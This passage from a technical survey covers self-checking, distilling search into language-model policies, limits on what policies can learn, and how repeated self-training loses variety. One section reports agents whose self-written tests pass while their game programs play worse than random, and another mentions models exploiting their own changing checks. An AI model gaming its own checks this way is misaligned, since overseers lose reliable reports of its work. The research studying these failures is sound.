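All these results come from one model that already specialised in mathematics. The same reward would strengthen errors from the first step in a model whose most common answer is usually wrong.

### Stricter prompted checks

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, relied on prompted judgement and made it hard to pass. Their models were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had already been through reasoning training. Each model wrote eight solutions to every question in a large collection, without access to the answers. It then applied three checks to each solution:

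1. It guessed the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question.
2. It looked for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judged whether the solution was correct.

The model ran each check five times, and a solution entered the training set only if it passed every time. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.3 to 69.3 per cent on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3 to 46.0 per cent on the HMMT, an average gain of 8.4 points. The average gain in mathematics was 3.2 points for the smallest model and 4.6 for the largest. On programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter model improved when trained on solutions that passed the checks but got worse when trained on unfiltered ones.

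Replacing the three checks with a simple question about correctness, also asked five times, reduced the average gain in mathematics from 8.4 to 4.9 points. This is consistent with different checks catching different mistakes. But the full procedure also made about four times as many calls to the model and had more chances to reject a solution, so its advantage may come partly from being stricter.

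To measure how much of the search's benefit the training had captured, Lee and Liang also ran the same checks at answer time on models without the training. This took up to 168 calls per problem, eight to write solutions and 160 to judge them. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 per cent on the AIME and 45.3 per cent on the HMMT this way, slightly less than its trained version scored with one call. The trained models did better in five of six such comparisons. The exception was the largest model on the AIME, where search added 5.7 points and training added 2.7. Lee and Liang did not use correct answers to produce the training data, but they did use them to choose which checkpoint to keep.

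### How close self-checking comes to true labels

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google, 2026) compares self-checking with checking against an answer key. It uses puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. If Ann says "Bob and I are both liars", for example, she must be lying and Bob must be truthful. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight.

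Each Gemma 3 model judged its own answers several times, and Qi and colleagues used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it accepted to those it rejected. In a second version, the model revised rejected answers using its own feedback, and training used pairs in which it had accepted the revision. These are the accuracies after one round:

| Parameters (billions) | Before training (%) | Self-checked (%) | Self-checked with revision (%) | Checked against true answers (%) |
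|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The figures for plain self-checking use the best of four thresholds. With the other three, the smallest model got worse. It improved when an answer key labelled its outputs, so it could learn from them even though it could not judge them itself. With self-checking, the largest model scored within 1 point of the result of training with true answers.

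A second round on harder puzzles raised the middle model's accuracy to 44.8 per cent with self-checking and 53.3 per cent with true answers. Self-checking improved the model's first attempts but left pass@32 almost unchanged. It mostly made the model more consistent on puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

Self-checking helped much less on broader mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 20,000 questions, many of which have no answer that a program can check. It then gained 1.6 points on a standard set of competition problems, 2.9 points on word problems with tables, and nothing on school mathematics. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model cannot tell flawed arguments from sound ones on open-ended questions, but they could not test this without an answer key.

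### Why the results differ

Qi and colleagues' gain of 1.6 points and Lee and Liang's gain of 8.4 both come from models with 4 billion parameters that trained on mathematics questions from related collections. Part of the difference is that Qi and colleagues' Gemma model had less room to improve, since it already solved 76 per cent of its test problems. But the starting level cannot be the whole explanation, because the Gemma model removed only about 7 per cent of its remaining errors, while Lee and Liang's Qwen model removed 25 per cent on the AIME and 11 per cent on the HMMT. The Qwen model could reason at much greater length than most older models (up to 32,768 tokens, or word fragments, per response) and had to approve a solution in all three of its different checks.

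Very small models also gave mixed results. Lee and Liang's smallest model improved, while the smallest Gemma model barely did. The training method may be one reason, because fine-tuning on accepted answers only leaves out a correct answer that the model wrongly rejects, whereas DPO lowers its probability. Song and colleagues' small models had no instruction training and had at most 512 tokens for reasoning.

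Some of the smallest Qwen model's gains may also have little to do with reasoning. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, rose from 16.7 to 26.4 per cent, but guessing would give 25 per cent. The original model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Lee and Liang discarded incomplete solutions before training, so the new model may mainly have learned to finish its solutions.

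The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw did not appear in the studies that trained for a round or two on a fixed set of judgements. This difference and their own experiment with fixed majority answers both suggest that a model can exploit its own check most easily when the check changes as the model trains.

### Training the model to check

All these methods rely on the model's existing ability to check its outputs. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained that ability directly. A model that can't find the flaw in a wrong solution can often find it when it also sees a correct one, because it only has to compare the two. They had Qwen3-8B criticise its own attempts with a correct solution in the prompt, and trained a second copy to give the same criticism without seeing that solution. They also rewarded the second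 copy for correct verdicts. This is also a form of distillation, but it transfers the ability to check answers rather than produce them.

In use, one copy of the model writes a solution, and the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong. If the verifier rejects the solution, the first copy revises it, for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this on science questions that the model had almost never answered correctly. Accuracy was 1.5 per cent without checking, 2.1 per cent with an untrained verifier and 21.0 per cent with the trained one. On mathematics problems, untrained verifiers' scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

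The poor result for untrained self-checking does not contradict Lee and Liang's result. Wu and Raghunathan deliberately chose questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, so even a low false-accept rate fills the accepted set with errors. Lee and Liang also included many questions that the model could answer.

Wu and Raghunathan then used reinforcement learning to train the generator to revise its solutions in response to the verifier's feedback. The reward depended only on the final revision, but the generator's first attempts improved too. In a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on hard mathematics problems without any checking rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent. Most of the improvement in first attempts remained when an untrained model gave itself feedback instead. On hard and very hard problems together, first-attempt accuracy rose from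 23.7 to 29.8 per cent with this version and to 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier. Both versions needed the correct final answers to calculate the reward, so neither could train on unsolved questions.

### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes both a program and its tests has even more control over the check. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised its program and tests together, while its parameters stayed fixed.

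In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than a program that pressed buttons at random. GPT-5.5's program for Pong passed all of its tests but lost every point.

The hidden evaluation changed how the games responded, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action, and the agents were not told. Some failures may come from conditions that no agent could have anticipated, although a program that loses every point in Pong would probably play badly under the normal rules too. The agents also had to discover what good play was, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem is given the question.

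Guo and colleagues give a lower bound on the errors of any check that uses only what the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting a revision that does no harm and $\beta$ the chance of accepting one that makes the program worse. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of everything the agent sees in these two cases. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If good and bad revisions look almost alike to the agent, with a distance of 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 40 per cent or more. Checking more carefully can't help unless it produces new evidence.

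Their remedy is to play a few hidden games with the old and new programs and keep the old one if the new one is clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its revision. In a small comparison on the game Breakout that allowed every method the same number of proposed revisions, four models averaged 7.7 points without protection, 15.4 with the hidden games, and 13.9 when the system used the agent's own tests instead and restored the old program after a rejection. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping programs that worked, and the agents' tests, though flawed, were good enough for that.

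In a larger set of runs on Breakout, showing the agent the hidden numerical scores after a rejection lowered the final result for five of six models and did not change it for the sixth.

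## The training step: which results of search a policy can learn

The new policy has to answer new prompts without the search. Even if every selected output is correct, the policy can do this only if those outputs share a pattern that the network can represent and training can find. For example, a developer can have perfect training data for factoring large numbers, but no one has published a useful policy trained on such data.

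### Perfect examples of factoring

Factoring means finding the primes that multiply to give a number. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. A developer can create training examples without factoring anything, because a computer can pick two large primes at random and multiply them in a fraction of a second. The product becomes the prompt, with the primes as its answer, so the supply of examples is unlimited. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, and the false-accept rate is zero.

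Even so, nobody has published a quick way for a network, or any other program on an ordinary computer, to factor the 617-digit numbers that the encryption system RSA commonly uses. Each number has 2,048 binary digits, or bits, and is the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits. There are about $10^{305}$ such primes, so a product from the training set will practically never come up again. Knowing the factors of nearby numbers doesn't help either. For example, 8,049 is 3 × 2,683, but 8,053 is prime.

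A network can learn a few patterns from the examples. For instance, if the product of two large primes ends in 7, the primes end in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9. Learning this lowers the training loss slightly but does little to find the factors. Nobody has proved that a quick method of factoring is impossible, so factoring is only a likely example of a result that no policy can learn.

### The factoring records of 2026

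In 2026, engineers factored three numbers from a public list of RSA challenges, after more than six years without a new one. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these attempts, gives these figures:

| Number | Bits | Date | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 processor-core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |
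| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | not given |

A GPU-year is a year of work by one graphics processor (GPU). Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 in ten days using up to 2,048 GPUs. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. Weis (2026) gives the two factors in *RSA-896*.

The software looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. For 8,051 this is easy, because $90^2 - 7^2 = 8{,}100 - 49 = 8{,}051$, so the factors are $90 - 7 = 83$ and $90 + 7 = 97$. For a number with 270 digits, the program has to collect a huge number of partial results and combine them into squares. It has to repeat this for every new number, and the factors of RSA-260 don't help it factor RSA-896.

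The records made the search faster, which lowers the cost of factoring any number. They did not replace the search with a policy that gives the answer at once. The amount of work for a number $n$ still grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left[\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3} (\ln n)^{1/3} (\ln \ln n)^{2/3}\right].$$

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. A 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much, which would be roughly a trillion GPU-years, though the extrapolation ignores practical limits such as memory. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, AI agents at Google DeepMind have made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

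This example could become out of date if somebody finds a quick way to factor. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not say which kind of cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from US government advice that the weaknesses probably affect 256-bit elliptic curves, which rely on a problem other than factoring, and that RSA might still be adequate for now. If somebody finds a quick way to factor, a developer could train a policy on the steps of the new algorithm, which would contain a pattern that nobody has managed to extract from products and their factors alone.

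### Realisability

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that a network of a given size and design can represent. Learning theorists call a target realisable if $\Pi$ contains it. In practice it is enough for $\Pi$ to contain something close to the selected distribution $\pi_{\text{sel}}$, which means that

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\text{sel}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

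is small, where TV is the total variation distance. If it is large, no amount of data or training will make the update error small, and the error can cancel the whole generation-verification gap.

The update error can be large even when the minimum is small. The developer may have too few examples to tell the right policy from others that fit the same data, or training may produce a worse policy than the best one in $\Pi$. More data can fix a shortage of examples but not a network that is too small, so it helps to know which problem the developer has.

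Huang and colleagues note that finding a language model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. For example, suppose a model is given a network of $n$ points. It colours each point red, green or blue at random, then writes "done" if no two linked points match, or a random digit if some do. Each answer with a valid colouring has probability $3^{-n}$, and every other answer has probability $3^{-n}/10$. So if a valid colouring exists, the model's most probable answer contains one.

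We can quickly sample from this model and calculate the probability of any answer. But a policy that always gave the most probable answer would have to solve the three-colouring problem, which is NP-complete. If networks of practical size can't solve it, as most computer scientists expect, then $\Pi$ contains a simple policy but not the improved policy that a perfect search would produce from it.

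This is a worst case, and a policy can still learn part of what a search finds. Many colouring problems are easy, and a network could learn to solve those even though it cannot learn to solve all of them. Fine-tuning on the solutions would then improve its average accuracy.

### Parallel search and serial computation

Best-of-64 runs the old policy 64 times in parallel and keeps the best output. That output took no more steps than the others, so the old policy could already write it in a single run. The new policy only has to learn to favour such outputs without generating the other 63 for comparison. For the median function, this means learning to write code that sorts the list, which works on every list.

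Sometimes the successful results of a search have nothing in common that a policy could learn. Suppose a model opens combination locks by guessing three-digit codes at random, and each lock verifies the guesses perfectly. With 3,000 guesses per lock, the model opens about 95 per cent of them. But if the locks' codes were set at random, training on the guesses that worked gives the model no information about the next lock's code.

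In a serial computation, by contrast, each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, a single pass can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can also solve. Many serial problems probably need deeper circuits.

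Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because each new token can use the results of earlier ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. If the developer trains it to give only the final answer, it may have just 100 layers for the same problem.

*Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a problem designed to resist shortcuts. The solver starts with 2 and squares it a million times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, a large product of two secret primes. Nobody has published a way to skip many of the steps without knowing the primes. Someone who knows them needs only about 2,000 squarings, and could therefore produce any number of correct training examples. A network trained on those examples would still have no known way to reach the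 answer in one pass.

Other long computations are easier to shorten. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. A network can learn to do in a few layers what a person does in a long list of steps, if a shorter method exists.

Tree search is partly serial because each simulation depends on the earlier ones. That may be one reason AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without its search.

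### Which reasoning methods a model could absorb

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) tested which kinds of extra work a language model could learn to do without. Yu, Xu and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 use several methods that write intermediate text before answering. They then discarded that text and fine-tuned the model to give the final answer directly. They had no answer key, so they kept the examples on which repeated runs agreed.

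One method has the model rephrase a question before answering it. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the original model was right 30.0 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 44.5 per cent when it rephrased the question first. After training, it was right 98.0 per cent of the time without rephrasing. The trained model probably did better than the method it learned from because the selection had removed many wrong answers from its training data.

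Another method rewrites the prompt to remove misleading material, such as a user's mistaken opinion about the answer. The model learned to ignore such material without rewriting the prompt. It also learned to give the verdicts of a method that judges two answers on several criteria separately and then combines the results.

Training on final answers did not improve the model's direct answers to school mathematics problems. The model solved more than half of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning, but fewer than one in ten when it had to answer directly. This fits the distinction between parallel and serial work. The model can consider several criteria, or ignore an irrelevant sentence, in a single pass, but the second calculation in a word problem often needs the result of the first.

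The network's depth does not fully explain the failure. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) removed the written steps gradually during training instead of all at once. Trained this way, Mistral 7B, which is a tenth the size of Yu and colleagues' model, solved more than half of the same kind of problems without writing any steps.

A later experiment with multiplication helps explain why the training method matters. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. It almost always failed when trained directly on the answers, but it learned the task when training began with written steps that were gradually removed. So the network could represent the calculation, but training directly on the answers did not find a way to do it, even with plenty of correct examples.

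The middle digits of a product depend on many pairs of digits and on the carries from earlier columns. With ordinary training, the network learned a solution that didn't track these. When Bai and colleagues also trained it to predict the running sums, it learned to multiply without writing out the steps. This suggests that a developer whose model can't imitate the results of a search should try training it on some of the intermediate results before concluding that the task is too hard.

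Larger models can also do more in a single pass. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring No CoT Math Time Horizon*, had models answer mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, could solve about half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in the AIME competition 3.5 minutes. The length of problems that models could solve with this success rate had been doubling about every nine months. The model itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

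### Models that search within their own answers

A policy can also learn to carry out the search itself, in text. An early example is *Stream of Search* by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), who trained a small language model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, as in 25 × 3 + 8 − 7 = 76. They trained the model on written records of search programs' runs, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions.

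The resulting model solved about half of new problems, while a model trained only on correct solutions, without the dead ends, solved about a quarter. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the searching model further on its own results. After this training, it solved 36 per cent of the problems it had previously failed to solve, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 learned through reinforcement learning to do something similar to search within a single answer. They try an approach, check it, and start again if it fails. Training taught them which steps are worth trying, but they still have to write the steps out for every prompt, so this saves only part of the compute that search uses.

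Suppose best-of-64 needs 64 answers of 500 tokens each, or 32,000 tokens. If a reasoning model reaches the same quality with one answer of 8,000 tokens, the developer saves only three quarters of the tokens, despite generating 1/64 as many answers. In Lee and Liang's self-checking experiment, the one call that replaced up to 168 could also be very long.

Training can also shorten the written search. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that its model's correct answers to the same question varied greatly in length. The team sampled eight answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. This is best-of-N with length as the score, and it works only while the model can still find the answer in fewer steps.

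### Training on the situations that the policy reaches

A policy that takes many steps can fail even if it imitates each step of the search well. If the training data comes only from the search's runs, it contains only situations that good decisions lead to. One mistake can take the policy into a situation unlike anything in the data, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the situations in its training data, and a task takes 100 steps. If it always recovers after a mistake, it gets one step wrong per task on average. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it gets about 37 wrong on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that in the worst case the total loss from mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps.

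Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current policy makes the decisions, and the expert (here the compute-heavy search) labels each situation the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier data, retrains the policy, and repeats. The policy therefore learns how to recover from its own mistakes. If recovering from a mistake adds little loss, the total loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

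*Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett, 2024) used DAgger to train a very small network to replace a slow search. The task is to find as many valuable items as possible, such as useful molecules for a drug, in a large collection with a limited number of tests. Always testing the most promising item is quick but can miss richer areas. The slow search also considers how each test would affect the choice of later ones, but this takes a long time in large collections.

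The network has five hidden layers with at most 32 units each. In each of 50 rounds, it ran on three artificial problems with 100 tests each, and the expert supplied its own choice at every step, for a total of about 15,000 decisions. The problems were small, so the expert could answer quickly. On real tasks, the trained network performed only slightly worse than the expert and used a fraction of the compute. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to collections of up to 6.7 million items.

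The choice of inputs probably did much to make the search learnable. For each item, the network receives four numbers: the chance that the item is valuable, the number of tests left, the sum of those chances for the item's nearest neighbours, and how similar the neighbours are to it. These numbers summarise much of what the expert works out by looking ahead. The same rule for weighing them works on collections of any size, whereas nobody knows of such a rule for factoring.

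Expert iteration in Hex also used positions from the network's own games. A language model fine-tuned on its own selected answers gets part of the same benefit, because it wrote the training text. But if the developer keeps only flawless solutions, the text contains no examples of recovering from a wrong step. The dead ends in the Countdown records provided such examples, which may be one reason they helped.

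To apply DAgger fully to a language model, a developer would have to restart the search from partial answers, including bad ones. With best-of-64 as the expert, restarting from 20 partial answers to one prompt would take 1,280 completions. Restarting only at the points where attempts tend to go wrong would take fewer.

### Distilling best-of-N directly

Fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-N discards the other outputs and their scores. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, instead train the policy to match the best-of-N distribution. Let $F(y)$ again be the probability that a sample from the old policy scores no higher than $y$. When duplicates are rare, $\pi_N(y \mid x)$ is approximately $N F(y)^{N-1} \pi(y \mid x)$. Minimising the KL divergence of the new policy from this distribution is then the same as maximising

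$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\big[\log F(y)\big] - \frac{1}{N-1}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

Copying best-of-N is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is $\log F(y)$, where $F(y)$ is the fraction of the old policy's outputs that score no higher than $y$. A larger $N$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the old policy. The developer can estimate $F(y)$ by sampling from the old policy, so every output contributes to training.

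An output that matches or beats half of the old policy's outputs gets a reward of about −0.69, one that matches or beats 99 per cent gets about −0.01, and the maximum is 0. A faulty verifier therefore can't produce an enormous reward by giving an output an enormous score, although it can still rank a worthless output first.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the policy can't represent the best-of-N distribution. Suppose half of the winning proofs use short algebra, which the model writes reliably, and half use long geometric constructions that it usually fails to finish. Fine-tuning on the winners minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})$, which becomes very large if the new policy gives a low probability to any common winner. The model therefore learns to start geometric proofs as often as algebraic ones, even though it fails to finish many of them.

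Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_N)$ mainly discourages outputs that best-of-N would rarely return, such as unfinished proofs. The model can avoid these by writing algebraic proofs almost every time, which makes it more reliable but less varied. Sessa and colleagues combine the two directions of the KL divergence. They also train in small steps, each time copying the best of a few samples from a recent version of the policy, so that the target stays close to what the policy can already do.

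### When the search pays for itself

Drawing 64 samples on each of 100,000 prompts takes 6.4 million generations. If one output from the new policy then replaces 64 from the old one, each query saves 63 generations, and the total saved matches the number used in the search after about 101,600 queries. This estimate leaves out the compute used for checking and fine-tuning, and any loss of quality.

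More generally, let $M$ be the number of training prompts, $N$ the number of samples per prompt, and $k$ the cost of matching the old best-of-N with the new policy, measured in generations by the old one. The number of queries needed to break even is

$$Q = \frac{MN}{N-k}.$$

When $k = 1$ and $N$ is large, $Q$ is slightly more than $M$. Doubling the samples per prompt doubles the compute used for the search, but roughly doubles the compute saved on each query. The break-even point therefore depends mostly on how many prompts the developer runs the search on.

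Different assumptions give these results for the same search:

| Assumption | Queries to break even |
|---|---|
| One output replaces 64 | 101,600 |
| The same, including one pass of fine-tuning | 106,300 |
| Four outputs replace 64 | 106,700 |
| One output replaces 64 but is 16 times as long | 133,300 |
| One output replaces only 16 | 426,700 |

The figure for fine-tuning uses the rule of thumb that training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. Including automatic checks would change little, because without fine-tuning the developer would also have had to check all 64 outputs for every later query.

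Partial success can still save most of the compute if a verifier is available when the policy is in use. If one output from the new policy matches the old policy's best-of-16, four outputs match the old best-of-64, which saves 60 generations per query. Without a verifier, the developer can't choose among the four outputs and gets only the quality of the old best-of-16. The old policy would have needed 16 generations to reach that quality, so each query saves 15.

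All these figures assume that the developer would otherwise have run the search for every query. Many developers would instead have used a single output from the old policy. For them, training improves the answers but adds 6.4 million generations of computation, or 0.64 per query over ten million queries.

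## Repeating the loop: continued gains, saturation and lost variety

After one round of search and training, the developer can search again with the improved policy. In Hex and Go this worked for many rounds, because each new network made the tree search stronger and the rules still scored every game correctly. Language models have often stopped improving after two or three rounds, and some could no longer find correct answers that the original model could.

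### What a second round needs

The second search has to beat the new policy, which is harder than beating the old one. The remaining errors are also harder for the check to catch, because the first round removed many of those it could detect.

In the earlier example, accuracy rises from 20 to 69 and then 95 per cent when the verifier's errors are independent. The generation-verification gap is 49 points in the first round, 26 in the second and 4 in the third, because few errors are left to remove. If the verifier repeats its mistakes, the gap is zero by the second round. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that the model makes few errors or that the verifier can't remove the ones that remain.

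The gap also vanishes when a model's answers stop varying. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time on every question. A perfect verifier that picks from eight answers would make it right almost always. Now suppose the model gives the same answer every time it sees a question, and is right on 70 per cent of questions. Its average accuracy is the same, but no verifier can improve it because each question has only one answer to pick from.

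Training on a fixed set of problems eventually stops producing gains, even with an exact check and varied answers. Once the model reliably solves every problem its search can solve, it gets new training data only from problems it used to fail and can now solve because of what it learned from the others.

### Saturation after two or three rounds

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about its own answers, accepted or rejected each one, and trained on those it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size, and larger models did not keep improving for longer than smaller ones.

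With the one-word check, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap nearly disappeared after one round. That round pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0 or 100 per cent, which left little variation for the next round to select from. The reasoned verdicts instead improved accuracy slightly on most questions.

The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k, measured with up to 128 answers per problem, rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. The trained model had stopped finding some correct answers that the original model gave occasionally. The same happened on competition mathematics.

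When the true answers replaced the model's verdicts, pass@k at large k no longer fell. It still fell when a much stronger verifier, a model with 72 billion parameters, did the checking, because on some questions the verifier accepted a wrong answer and the smaller model converged on it.

Qi and colleagues got a similar result from three rounds of self-checking on the same easy logic puzzles. The first round raised their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by almost 10 points, to 40.7 per cent, but the next two raised it only to 43.3 and 44.1. The third round lowered accuracy at three of the four thresholds they tried for accepting an answer.

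### How rare correct answers disappear

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 5 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 95 per cent. If the check accepts the wrong answer twice as often as the correct one, perhaps because the correct one uses an unfamiliar method, each round of training halves the odds of a correct answer. Before training, 64 samples have a 96 per cent chance of including a correct answer. After five rounds, the chance is 10 per cent. The model's average accuracy may still rise, because the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones on most other problems.

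An exact check prevents this, but a rare method can still disappear by chance. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 95 per cent of the time and with geometry 5 per cent, and both solutions are correct. A batch of eight solutions has a 66 per cent chance of containing no geometric ones, and a policy that copied such a batch exactly would use only algebra. Later batches come from that policy, so geometry can't return. The model still solves this problem, but it may now fail on another one that needs geometry.

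Real training uses thousands of problems and doesn't copy any single batch exactly, so a method would usually fade over many rounds. That may be why three rounds with true answers did no visible harm in Song and colleagues' experiment.

The model is especially at risk of losing its ability to solve the hardest problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, that problem adds nothing to training, but training on other problems still changes the parameters that occasionally produced a solution to it.

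### Do models gain new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a long dispute by measuring pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The rewards came from known answers and unit tests rather than from the models' grading of their own work. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

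In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily. On another set, training increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not teach it new ways to reason.

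Two further findings support them. The original model could also solve almost every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model solved. It also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this was checked on only two problems. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k for both small and large k.

They also measured how much of the possible benefit of search the training had captured. With each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's first attempt scored more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. An actual search would match pass@256 only with a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer, but the difference suggests that much was left to amortise.

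### The replies and the position in 2026

Some of the original models' late successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. A model with more varied answers also makes more distinct guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to conclude much. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

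Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that other researchers reached more favourable conclusions by training for longer or by judging the reasoning as well as the final answer. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually let the trained model overtake the original.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple tasks it can already solve lets it build complex solutions that it could not produce before. Making existing skills more reliable can be enough to bring a problem within practical reach. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on the separate steps raises the success rate on each to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem 35 per cent of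 the time, and pass@256 rises from 22 to almost 100 per cent.

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, again found that the trained model's lead disappeared. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a combination of the two models. It samples each token from the original model unless the two disagree about the most probable next token, in which case it uses the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved:

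| Attempts | Original model (%) | Trained model (%) | Combination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The combination kept most of the improvement in first attempts and solved 6.1 points more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the original model is less certain, because the confidence interval for that lead includes zero. Choosing between the two models at random for each whole answer, with a 92 per cent chance of using the trained one, solved only about 61 per cent of the problems in 256 attempts.

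So the improvement in accuracy and the loss of variety are at least partly separable. Among 16 answers to a problem, the original model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. The combination is a research tool rather than a low-compute replacement for training, because both models have to run at every token.

Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning merely makes the original model's most probable answers more probable. They compared it with a sampling method that does this directly, by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling. On an easier set of problems, the sampling method raised accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 13 for reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain.

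The trained model's choices were also hard to imitate with simple rules. It began its answers with "Alright", and making the original model do the same recovered 35 per cent of the gain. It often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the original model write it by a fixed rule cut its accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, and inserting the word at fixed points can't reproduce that.

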